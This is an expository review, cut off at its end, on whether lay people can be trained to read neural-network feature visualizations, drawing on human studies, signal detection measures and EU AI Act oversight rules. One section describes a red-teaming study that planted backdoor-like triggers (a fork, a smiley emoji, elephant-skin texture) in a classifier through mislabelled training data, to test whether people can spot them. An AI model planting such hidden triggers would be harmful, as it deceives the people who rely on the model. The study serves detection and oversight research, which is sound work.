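# Can non-experts learn to read neural network explanations through perceptual training?

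## What is a feature visualization, and what would it mean to read one well?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that shows what one part of a neural network responds to. To make one, a computer adjusts the pixels of an image until that part responds as strongly as possible. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, and so far researchers have mostly made the pictures for one another. Some show recognisable things such as fur, eyes or balls, while others are hard to describe. People can learn to read difficult images. Radiologists, for example, see things in a scan that a layperson misses, and much of that skill comes from practice. Researchers have done little to test whether people with no background in machine learning could learn to read feature visualizations the same way, and well enough to help check AI systems.

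### Making the image

Feature visualization has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes feature visualization as the same search for a neuron's preferred stimulus, except that a computer can build the stimulus from scratch.

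The networks discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs) used as image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a label such as "school bus". The photograph passes through a series of layers, each with many channels. A channel applies one small pattern detector at every position in the image, and a neuron is that detector at a single position. For a given image, each neuron produces a number called its activation, which is higher when the neuron responds more strongly. A channel's activation is usually the average over all positions. A unit is the neuron or channel a researcher has chosen to explain. Units in early layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and units in later layers to objects or parts of objects.

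The standard way to visualize a unit is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009 and which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still presents in much the same form. Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal parameters. Activation maximization holds those fixed and adjusts the picture:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Compute the unit's activation and, for every pixel value, how much the activation would change if that value went up slightly. These slopes together are the gradient.
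3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation passes a chosen threshold, or for a set number of steps.

Left alone, this procedure tends to produce garbage. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier confidently labels "bell pepper" and in which a person sees only fine-grained noise. There are a great many ways to push an activation up by changing pixels, and most of them look like nothing. So researchers subtract a penalty for illegibility, and search for

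$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[a(x) - \lambda R(x)].$$

Here $x$ is an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the unit's activation when the network receives that image. The penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image looks less natural. One common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckled images. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. "Arg max" means that $x^*$ is the image that makes the bracketed expression largest, not the largest value itself. In practice the search finds a good image, but not necessarily the best one.

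The noise comes back when $\lambda$ is zero. If the penalty is total variation, a very large $\lambda$ produces a flat patch of one colour, because nothing is smoother, so researchers have to choose a value in between. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) applies the method to networks for brain scans and uses $\lambda = 10$ throughout, but that value means little elsewhere because its effect depends on the scale of $R$.

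There are other ways to get a legible picture. The method described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017), which most of the experiments on human readers use, randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step. This suppresses patterns that activate the unit only at one exact alignment. A stronger approach generates the image with a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer may no longer know which parts came from the unit and which from the second network.

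Even a clean image takes some interpreting. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that appears to respond to fur, although a viewer who saw only its first image, which contains eyes and downward curves, would naturally take it for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues generated several more images for the same unit, adding a term to the formula that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all showed fur. Real photographs supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

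Those photographs are natural exemplars, real images from a dataset that strongly activate the unit. They are the obvious alternative to feature visualizations and are easy to look at, but they are ambiguous. If a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a viewer cannot tell from that photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Advocates of synthetic images hope that optimization will keep what causes the response and drop what merely tends to appear beside it.

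A single unit may also not be the right thing to explain. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars. Any combination of activations across a layer defines a direction in the network's activity, and some directions may correspond to one clear concept where single units do not. In 2017 Olah and colleagues wrote that they had almost no clue how to select the meaningful directions. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find them. A second network learns to split the first network's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each part is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers can make images or collect exemplars for it just as they do for a unit.

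### Why anyone would want non-experts to read them

One reason to involve non-experts is that there are too many units for specialists to look at them all. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) notes that a CNN has dozens of layers with hundreds or thousands of units each, and there are many networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) adds a reason of principle, that explanations should be usable by anyone affected by an algorithm's decision.

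The EU's AI Act also pushes in this direction, though not very specifically. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026, these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and be able to interpret that output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a background in machine learning or mentions feature visualizations, and an "interpretation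 tool" could be something much simpler.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I. The same reform softened a more general training duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies must support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

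A more speculative motive is speed. One proposal on an AI safety forum is to turn a model's activations into a continuous video that people would get used to reading as they watched.

### Three tests of reading

"Reading well" needs a definition that an experimenter can check. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticized researchers for relying largely on a feeling that they would know a good explanation when they saw it. They proposed giving people an explanation and measuring what they could then do. Three tests of this kind, in rough order of difficulty, cover most of what an overseer might need.

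The easiest test of reading a feature visualization is to predict which image activates a unit. Borowski and colleagues showed participants up to nine feature visualizations of a unit and, in some conditions, images that minimize its activation. Participants also saw two ordinary photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it very weakly. They chose the one they thought activated it strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned the right answer. Untrained people do this well above chance. The task is deliberately easy because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of activation. A participant can succeed by spotting a resemblance without forming any idea of what the unit does.

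Predicting how a change to an image will affect a unit's activation requires a more precise understanding of what the unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different spot. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. The instructions avoided jargon and referred to images that a machine "favors". If the unit responds to a dog's eyes, a general impression that it responds to dogs is not enough to predict that covering the eyes will reduce its activation more than covering the ears.

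People can partly guess the answer to this kind of question from the photograph alone, by assuming that the main object matters, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran a control group that saw no visualizations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) takes the same precaution with language models. A predictor guesses how a model will answer an altered question, first without an explanation of the model's original answer and then with one, and the paper credits the explanation only with the improvement.

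The hardest test, and the one closest to oversight, is to judge whether a network has a fault. The experimenter needs to know the right answer, so Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the faults themselves in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They retrained an image classifier on data with a few false labels, which gave it 12 faults. One was to label images that contain a fork as a cicada, which it did about 31% of the time. An ordinary test set would not expose this fault unless it included forks. They then generated images from the network with nine methods, including feature visualization, and measured how much the images helped people identify triggers such as the fork.

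A non-expert who can make out a fork in a visualization needs only everyday knowledge, not machine learning, to judge whether it belongs there. Forks and food appear together in photographs, so a fork in the visualization of a food label is unremarkable, but a fork in the visualization of "cicada" is a fault. The experiment was still easier than real oversight, because its participants were looking for a trigger they knew existed. An overseer usually has one network and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

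### What practice could change, and how to score it

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement in what a person can see or tell apart, produced by practice or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Perceptual Learning* (2017), which builds on the psychologist Eleanor Gibson's 1963 definition, distinguishes it from a mere change of belief. For example, someone has learned perceptually if, after several hundred examples, they find that fur stands out in a new image, but not if they have only been told that a unit responds to fur. The change can be in where people look. Expert football defenders watch an opponent's hips for longer than novices do, because the hips reveal the next move. Researchers who work with networks have described something like this in themselves. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) reports that watching activations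 change live in front of a webcam "helps build valuable intuitions", which is encouraging but is an impression rather than a measurement.

Measuring it takes care because the percentage of correct answers mixes sensitivity with response bias. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, and response bias is a tendency towards one answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who must say whether they have seen each of a set of faces before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a $d'$ of about 2.0. The second person tells old faces from new equally well but says "old" too often. Similarly, an overseer who can see the faults in networks but flags nearly every network as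 faulty could look incompetent, and would need different training from one who cannot see the faults.

For such yes-or-no judgments, $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z(p)$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Most experiments on feature visualizations use two-choice tasks instead, and there the conversion is

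$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(p),$$

with $p$ the proportion correct. The square root comes from the comparison. Suppose that each image gives the viewer a noisy impression of how well it fits the unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the right image scores $d'$ higher on average. The viewer picks whichever image scores higher. The difference between two independent noisy scores has a mean of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the viewer is right with probability $p = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve up to that point. Turning this around gives the formula. For 75% correct, $z(0.75)$ is about 0.674 and $d'$ is about 0.95. Guessing (50%) gives 0, and 90% gives about 1.81, so the step from 75% to 90% nearly doubles sensitivity. The formula assumes that the viewer has no preference for the left or right image.

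Two-choice tasks remove most of the effect of bias, which is convenient in a laboratory but a little misleading about oversight, where bias matters a great deal. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives how much evidence an ideal observer should require before saying "yes". The answer depends on prevalence (the share of cases that contain what the observer is looking for) and on how bad each kind of error is. If one network in a hundred has a fault and both errors are equally bad, the evidence should be at least 99 times as likely to come from a faulty network as from a sound one. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of faults, and any evidence that favours a fault is enough. Landy cites research in which people chose this threshold badly when one kind of case was much more common than the other.

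Transfer is improvement on images, categories or tasks that the training did not include. For feature visualizations, it could mean reading new photographs for a familiar unit, units the person has never seen, or another network, or moving from picking images to finding faults. An overseer would need most of these, because practising on the network being inspected requires somebody to know the answers already. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the benefits of perceptual learning are tied to the environment in which it took place, and the trained habit can become a liability elsewhere.

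Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is correct on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Borowski et al. and Zimmermann et al. both asked people to rate their confidence in three steps, from "not confident" to "very confident". These ratings can show whether people are right more often when they feel surer, but they can't fully establish calibration because nobody has said what percentage "very confident" stands for.

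## How well do people read feature visualizations without training?

Untrained people using feature visualizations do better than chance on most of the tests researchers have tried. They do well when choosing between two photographs at opposite extremes of activation, but most of that advantage disappears when the photographs are slightly less extreme or when the question is which part of a photograph matters. Natural exemplars have generally helped people at least as much as synthetic images. Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns older networks. Measurements from 2026 cover newer networks but use a different test, so the two sets of results can't be read as a single trend.

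### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues first tested ten people who already knew about CNNs, some of whom had used feature visualizations themselves. Participants did the two-photograph task for 45 units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s on which researchers had developed most of the feature visualization technique. In some blocks of trials, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating feature visualizations for reference. In others they saw the same number of natural exemplars, and in the rest they saw no reference images.

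Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations ($d' \approx 1.29$) and 92% of the time with natural exemplars ($d' \approx 1.99$). Without reference images, they performed close to chance, so the two photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Participants were also more confident with natural exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

This result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the natural exemplars as a simple baseline. The test images were photographs too, which arguably gave the natural exemplars an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on real photographs, and that advocates of feature visualization had promised a more precise account of that behavior. This seems right for an overseer whose system will process real photographs.

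Their second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 lay people, and varied how many reference images they saw. The experimenters told the lay participants that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". With a single strongly activating image, people scored 64% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. With the full set of 18 images, they scored 72% and 91%, so the extra images helped much more when they were photographs.

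That 72% is ten points below the score for the same kind of trial in the first experiment. Lay people did about as well as the experts, so including them does not explain the drop. Part of it may be chance, since both experiments were small and many of the units were different. But a later online version suggests that the lower score is more typical. Zimmermann and colleagues gave a shortened test to 260 crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. They scored 65% with feature visualizations and 84% with natural exemplars. Each worker answered only nine scored trials, and the average session lasted less than four minutes. For a complete novice, 65% to 72% is therefore a better starting estimate than the 82% in the original abstract.

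Accuracy varied widely between units. For some units, all ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly with both kinds of reference image. The images for these units typically showed a clear object part or shape. For the hardest unit with feature visualizations, only four of the ten were right, but nine were right with natural exemplars. Another unit showed the reverse pattern. Borowski and colleagues admit that correct answers often surprised them and that they could not tell how participants had found them. Units they had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones, so the attractive examples in publications do not seem far from typical, at least on this test.

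### Signs of practice within a session

Borowski and colleagues designed their experiments to test the images rather than learning, but the experiments still show some signs of learning through practice. Most participants said afterwards that they had changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay participants in particular said that the feedback after each trial had helped them find new strategies. They mentioned looking for colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. A few worked by exclusion, finding the photograph that resembled the least activating images and choosing the other one. This makes sense in a two-choice test, but it doesn't help an overseer who has only one image to judge.

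There is little evidence that any of this improved accuracy. At the end of the first experiment, participants repeated six trials for each kind of reference image: the three they had been most confident about and the three they had been least confident about. They did slightly better the second time with natural exemplars and slightly worse with feature visualizations. This is odd, because they had already seen the answers, and many said they remembered the trials. Each result is based on only 60 answers, six from each of ten people, so slight changes in either direction mean little, but there was no large gain.

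Before and after the main trials, participants in the second experiment also rated how well the feature visualizations of three units explained photographs that activate those units, from −100 ("not intuitive") to +100 ("intuitive"). Average ratings were close to neutral, and participants disagreed widely. Ratings rose significantly after the trials for one of the three units. About an hour of viewing may therefore make some of these images feel more natural, but higher ratings are not evidence that people read them better. Several participants found the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable.

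Participants were unlikely to learn much here because, apart from the repeats, each trial with feature visualizations concerned a new unit. Being told the answer for a unit that responds to fur doesn't help with the next unit, which may respond to diagonal stripes. Only a general way of looking can carry over, such as giving less weight to the strange colours that run through many synthetic images. An overseer needs that general skill, but it takes longer to acquire, and participants had only a few dozen trials.

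### Predicting what happens when part of the photograph disappears

In the covering test, people judge which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. Zimmermann and colleagues ran it on 18 units of GoogLeNet with five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw a different kind of reference image, or none. The covering square's sides were 40% as long as the photograph's. Workers practised on easy examples with feedback until they got four out of four right, then did the main trials without feedback.

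Workers with feature visualizations scored 68%, and workers with no reference images scored 60%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and other reference images worked about as well. Workers scored 66 to 67% with natural exemplars, and the same with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Another group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. They did no better, although the blurring would seem to make the task easier.

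The 60% comes from common sense about photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would score by following a fixed rule without looking at any reference images. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives about 63%, as does choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer region, such as a patch of blue sky. People with feature visualizations beat these rules by about five percentage points. Training people to look for the main object would raise their scores without teaching them anything about the network.

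| Test and readers | Feature visualizations | Natural exemplars | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 experts | 82% (1.29) | 92% (1.99) | near 50% |
| Two photographs, 10 experts and 13 lay people | 72% (0.82) | 91% (1.90) | not tested |
| Two photographs, 260 crowd workers | 65% (0.54) | 84% (1.41) | not tested |
| Covered photograph, 50 crowd workers per column | 68% (0.66) | 66–67% (about 0.6) | 60% (0.36) |

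The numbers in brackets are $d'$ values. They are approximate because they are calculated from scores averaged over people and units. In the bottom row, much of the sensitivity comes from the photograph itself, as the last column shows.

The two lead authors also took the test under all five conditions. They had designed the task, chosen the practice examples and seen the same photographs several times, yet they did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers. They treat their scores as an estimate of the best that people can do. This is probably the most discouraging result from these experiments for anyone hoping to train readers. But it comes from only two people, and it reflects long familiarity with the method rather than practice with corrections.

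Accuracy again varied widely between units. People were at or just above chance for most units and did very well for a few. For one of the easy units, the reference images and the test photographs all showed what looks like a yellow and black pattern. People also tended to do better when the two squares changed the unit's activation by very different amounts. Some of the mistakes therefore came on near ties, where even a good understanding of the unit might not be enough to choose correctly.

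Workers who saw feature visualizations agreed with each other less than workers who saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people take more consistent information from photographs because they are used to them. If they are right, part of the problem is unfamiliarity, which practice could reduce. But more agreement would not help if everyone settled on the same wrong reading.

### Other networks, and less extreme photographs

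GoogLeNet was one old network, and larger ones might have been easier to read. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by giving more than 1,900 crowd workers the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable parameters. Some were trained on about a million photographs, and others on 400 million.

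With natural exemplars, people scored roughly 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet. People did worse with feature visualizations on all seven networks for which the experimenters made them. The other two networks were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches, and there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualizations for them. Among the seven, the more accurate classifiers tended to have less readable feature visualizations. One network, trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, had significantly more readable feature visualizations than the ordinary version of the same network.

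More worryingly, scores with feature visualizations fell close to chance when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the test slightly harder for two of the networks. The standard test uses the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The harder version used photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead. The contrast between them was still large, since a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Scores with natural exemplars also fell sharply, and kept falling as the photographs were drawn from less extreme percentiles.

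The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else just below, because the reference images would then be irrelevant to the question. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, since two different causes can produce overlapping activations. Either way, the score on extreme photographs is a limited guide for oversight, because it measures how well people understand the rare images that excite a unit most, and a working system mostly processes other images.

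People also seemed to have little sense of when they had read a feature visualization correctly. Workers' confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost all the networks when they saw natural exemplars, but for two networks at most when they saw feature visualizations.

The study is a clean measurement of untrained reading because workers could take part only once, a rule meant to avoid "biases introduced through learning effects". Within that session, they had to solve at least five practice trials and got feedback on every trial, including the 40 that counted. A technical fault let some workers come back, so the experimenters excluded their answers and recruited replacements. They rejected about 10,600 responses for this reason alone, though these remain in the published dataset. The largest dataset on how people read units therefore has almost no evidence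 of how a second session would affect performance.

Even these modest scores may overstate how well people read feature visualizations. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) points out that people can often solve a two-photograph trial by category. If a unit responds to fish scales, for example, the strongly activating images will all show fish and the weakly activating ones may all show dogs, so people can choose the fish without noticing the scales. The study tried to prevent this by using weakly activating images from the same or related categories. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but it dropped steeply for single neurons in the deepest part of the network. The control only partly worked because many units had no weakly activating images from closely matching categories.

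The same study found that directions combining many neurons were easier to read than single neurons, especially in deep layers. This is one reason recent experiments have moved away from single neurons.

### Scores on more recent networks

The current measurement comes from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), which tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers on 228 people. For each feature, a participant saw a feature visualization, several natural exemplars, and heatmaps showing where the feature appeared in those exemplars. The participant then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. This task is more natural than choosing between two photographs, and harder to pass by recognising a category. Someone who knows only that the feature relates to turtles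 must still choose between the shell, the head and the surrounding mud.

Average scores ranged from 71% to 86%, depending on the network. The experimenters ranked every point in the new photograph by its importance to the feature, scored each click by the rank of the point it landed on, and rescaled the result so that a point of average importance counts as 50%. A score of 86% means that people typically clicked on places that mattered much more than average. It is not the percentage of correct answers, so it is not an improvement on the 82% from 2021.

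Participants always saw the feature visualization together with photographs and heatmaps, so we also cannot tell from the scores how much the visualization contributed. A heatmap removes much of a photograph's ambiguity because it shows whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch. The experiment shows that untrained people can do fairly well when they see all of these together, for the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction on each image.

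People read some networks substantially better than others. They did best, at 86%, on a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and worst, at 71%, on DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. A network's classification accuracy did not predict how readable it was. A better predictor was how closely its grouping of objects into broad kinds matched people's, measured by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. The correlation was 0.84, but six networks are too few to give much confidence in it. If it holds up, some networks may be hard to read because they group objects differently from people, and a course for overseers of such a network would have to teach unfamiliar categories as well as an unfamiliar kind of picture.

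Naming a feature is also easier than predicting its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, surveyed 16 people on two sparse autoencoder features, using only natural images. Most participants correctly identified one feature as branches and the other as water, but they had much more trouble predicting how strongly each would respond to new images. Their predictions correlated with the true activations at about 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with considerable disagreement between participants. Two features are too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that asking trainees what a feature means may overstate how well they can predict its activations. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) includes both kinds of task on a larger scale, with some participants clicking on the feature's location and others describing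 it in their own words.

### Looking for planted faults

Casper and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to an overseer's job, a search for 12 planted faults. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images made with a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For every fault, participants chose the trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would score 12.5%.

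One fault made the classifier label any photograph "bullfrog" when a smiley emoji was pasted into it, and another made it label a photograph "ice cream" when the photograph was given the texture of elephant skin. Other faults were triggered by an object that was really in the photograph, like the fork that led to the label "cicada". No method worked well for faults triggered by texture or style. The best individual methods helped people with many of the other faults, but none raised the average score above 50%. People scored highest when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the difference was not statistically significant.

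Picking the right option out of eight is harder than picking it out of two, so the 50% score is not directly comparable with the two-choice scores. If each option gives the viewer an independent noisy impression, as the two-choice formula assumes, a 50% score corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.34, which would give about 83% in a two-choice task. So people with the best images were about as sensitive to planted faults as the experts in the first experiment were to activations. That is respectable for untrained people, but it is not good enough to certify a network, since they missed half the faults even when the answer was among the listed options.

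The results for feature visualization depended on how the computer generated the image and which unit the experimenters visualized, neither of which a reader controls. The standard method of Olah and colleagues was among the worst of the nine methods. A variant that uses a small second network to generate the image was among the best, provided that the experimenters visualized the right unit.

The other problem was choosing which unit to visualize. Visualizing the output unit for the faulty label, such as "cicada", worked better than visualizing ten internal neurons that contribute strongly to that label. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises something like a fork through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons add distractions. This complicates the idea of training people to read inner units, because a reader could describe each of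 the ten neurons perfectly and still not know that the network mistakes forks for cicadas.

Casper and colleagues caution that their results could easily reflect quirks of the test's design, since it used twelve faults and a multiple-choice format. They also note that planted faults tend to link trigger and label unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. But their participants received no training, and the experiment doesn't show how many misses were due to uninformative images and how many to inexperienced readers.

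### What equal scores for experts and lay people mean

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to read feature visualizations better than lay people, but found no significant difference ($p = 0.44$). Expertise also did not change how much better people did with photographs than with visualizations. This is encouraging for non-expert oversight, because it suggests that people can do this kind of task without knowing what a convolution is. A course could start with images and postpone or omit lectures on network architecture.

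A comparison of 10 people with 13 can only detect large differences, so the lack of a clear gap between experts and beginners does not show that there is nothing to learn. The published test statistic implies a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval that includes both zero and a gap of more than one standard deviation. Within the expert group, greater familiarity with feature visualizations went with lower scores on synthetic images in the first experiment and higher scores in the second. Some familiarity levels had only one person, so neither pattern deserves much weight.

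The larger problem is that the experts' experience would have given them little repeated feedback on whether they had interpreted a unit correctly. They had worked with CNNs, and many had read about feature visualizations or made some. Comparing them with lay people is a bit like comparing engineers who build X-ray machines with the general public to find out whether people can learn to read X-rays. The engineers know a great deal about how the image is produced, but they have not spent years making diagnoses and being corrected.

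The covering test is stronger evidence for the pessimist. The two authors who took it knew the task itself thoroughly, not only the technology, yet this gained them a few percentage points at most. The natural explanation is that the images do not contain the answer, in which case experts and beginners would reach the same limit however long they practised. But the authors had no systematic feedback on the main trials either, and readers who practise without correction can stay at the same level for a long time.

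In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, the same people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs for the same kind of unit, so they could spot what a set of images had in common. The 19-point gap must come from the synthetic images, either because these leave out information that the photographs contain or because people do not yet know how to extract it. Testing more networks or more untrained people cannot separate these two possibilities; someone has to train people and test them again. *Local vs distributed representations* makes a similar point about all such tests, arguing that understanding a complex visual pattern "usually requires procedural learning with feedback", which a score from single trials on ever-changing units does not measure.

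## Have people been trained to predict neural networks, and did it work?

Apparently nobody has yet trained people over several sessions to read feature visualizations. A brief search of arXiv, PubMed Central and the open web in December 2026 found no such study, though a longer search might. The most similar experiments taught people with other kinds of explanation, mostly in a single short session. In some, people got better at predicting one model's behavior, especially when the model followed a simple rule that the explanation revealed. None showed that people got better at reading explanations of a model they hadn't seen before.

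Experiments on feature visualizations have given participants little chance to learn, and Borowski and colleagues tried to prevent learning. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 191 people took part for roughly seven minutes each.

### Three things that practice can improve

A person can get better at predicting a classifier without getting better at reading explanations. Suppose the classifier labels photographs as huskies or wolves. With practice, the person may improve at the underlying task of telling huskies from wolves, which is enough to predict a classifier that is usually right. Or they may learn a pattern specific to this classifier, such as that it labels any photograph with snow as a wolf. Skill at reading explanations is the ability to look at an explanation, even one for an unfamiliar classifier, and work out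 what the classifier relies on.

An overseer who works with one system for years could rely on knowing how it usually behaves, at least until someone updates the model, but inspecting new systems requires being able to read explanations.

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans gave 15 people with no medical background nine sessions of practice at sensing abnormality in breast scans. Afterwards, the participants' scores agreed more closely with a neural network's. This shows that learning a task can bring people's answers closer to a model's without being trained to predict it.

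What an experiment measures depends mainly on its final test. If the test compares people's answers with the truth, it measures skill at the task. If it compares them with the model's answers and shows no explanation, it measures knowledge of the model's habits, mixed with task skill unless the model is often wrong. To isolate reading skill, an experimenter would need to test people on a model that was not part of the training, with and without explanations, before and after the course:

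$$G = (A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}})_{\text{after}} - (A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}})_{\text{before}}.$$

Here $A$ is the share of the new model's answers that people predict correctly, and $G$ is the gain in reading skill. For example, suppose explanations raise a novice's score from 60% to 65% before the course, and from 70% to 85% after it. The score with explanations has risen by 20 points, but $G$ is only 10 points, because the novice's score without explanations has also risen by 10 points. None of the experiments below used this full design.

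### Fifteen examples of a classifier's behaviour

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest experiment on learning to predict a model's answers, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed data from the 723 who passed the attention checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The session took five to eight minutes.

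Most participants also saw a heatmap (also called a saliency or attribution map) with each training image. A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered most to the classifier's answer, so unlike a feature visualization, it explains a single decision. Six groups saw heatmaps, each made with a different method. A seventh group saw no heatmaps, and an eighth saw maps of what stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so the tests measured knowledge of how the classifier behaves, not skill at reading explanations. Participants didn't have to remember much, because they could look back at the five examples they had just studied.

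There were three classifiers. One labelled huskies and wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Both were wrong on half of the images shown, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50%. The third labelled leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. The experimenters did not balance right and wrong answers for the leaves, because they did not expect lay people to know any botany. Participants may therefore have learned some botany as well as how the classifier labelled leaves.

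| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Irrelevant map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

The percentages are averages over the three tests, calculated from the published scores. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no heatmap.

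Heatmaps helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. People who had trained with Grad-CAM, the best method for that classifier, scored 78% after five examples and 84% after fifteen, while people without heatmaps went from 56% to 63%. Most of the advantage was already there after five examples. This looks more like people noticing a rule they could state in a sentence ("it goes by the snow") than like perceptual learning, which usually builds up over many examples. If so, telling them the rule might have worked just as well as training them.

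With the foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average of all. Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the failure was how similar the highlighted parts of the two categories were. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both foxes, people know where to look but not whether the shape, size or colour of the ears matters. Neither how accurately the heatmaps reflected the classifier nor how complicated they looked explained the failure.

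*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also concludes that heatmaps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model detects there. The thesis turns to methods that extract a model's concepts and displays them with feature visualization. This is a good reason to try synthetic images on the fox problem, but not evidence that they would help. Colin and colleagues note that their procedure would also work with feature visualizations, so the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

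They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. The group with irrelevant maps scored three points lower than the group without maps on huskies and wolves and four points lower on foxes, but slightly higher on leaves. With about 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

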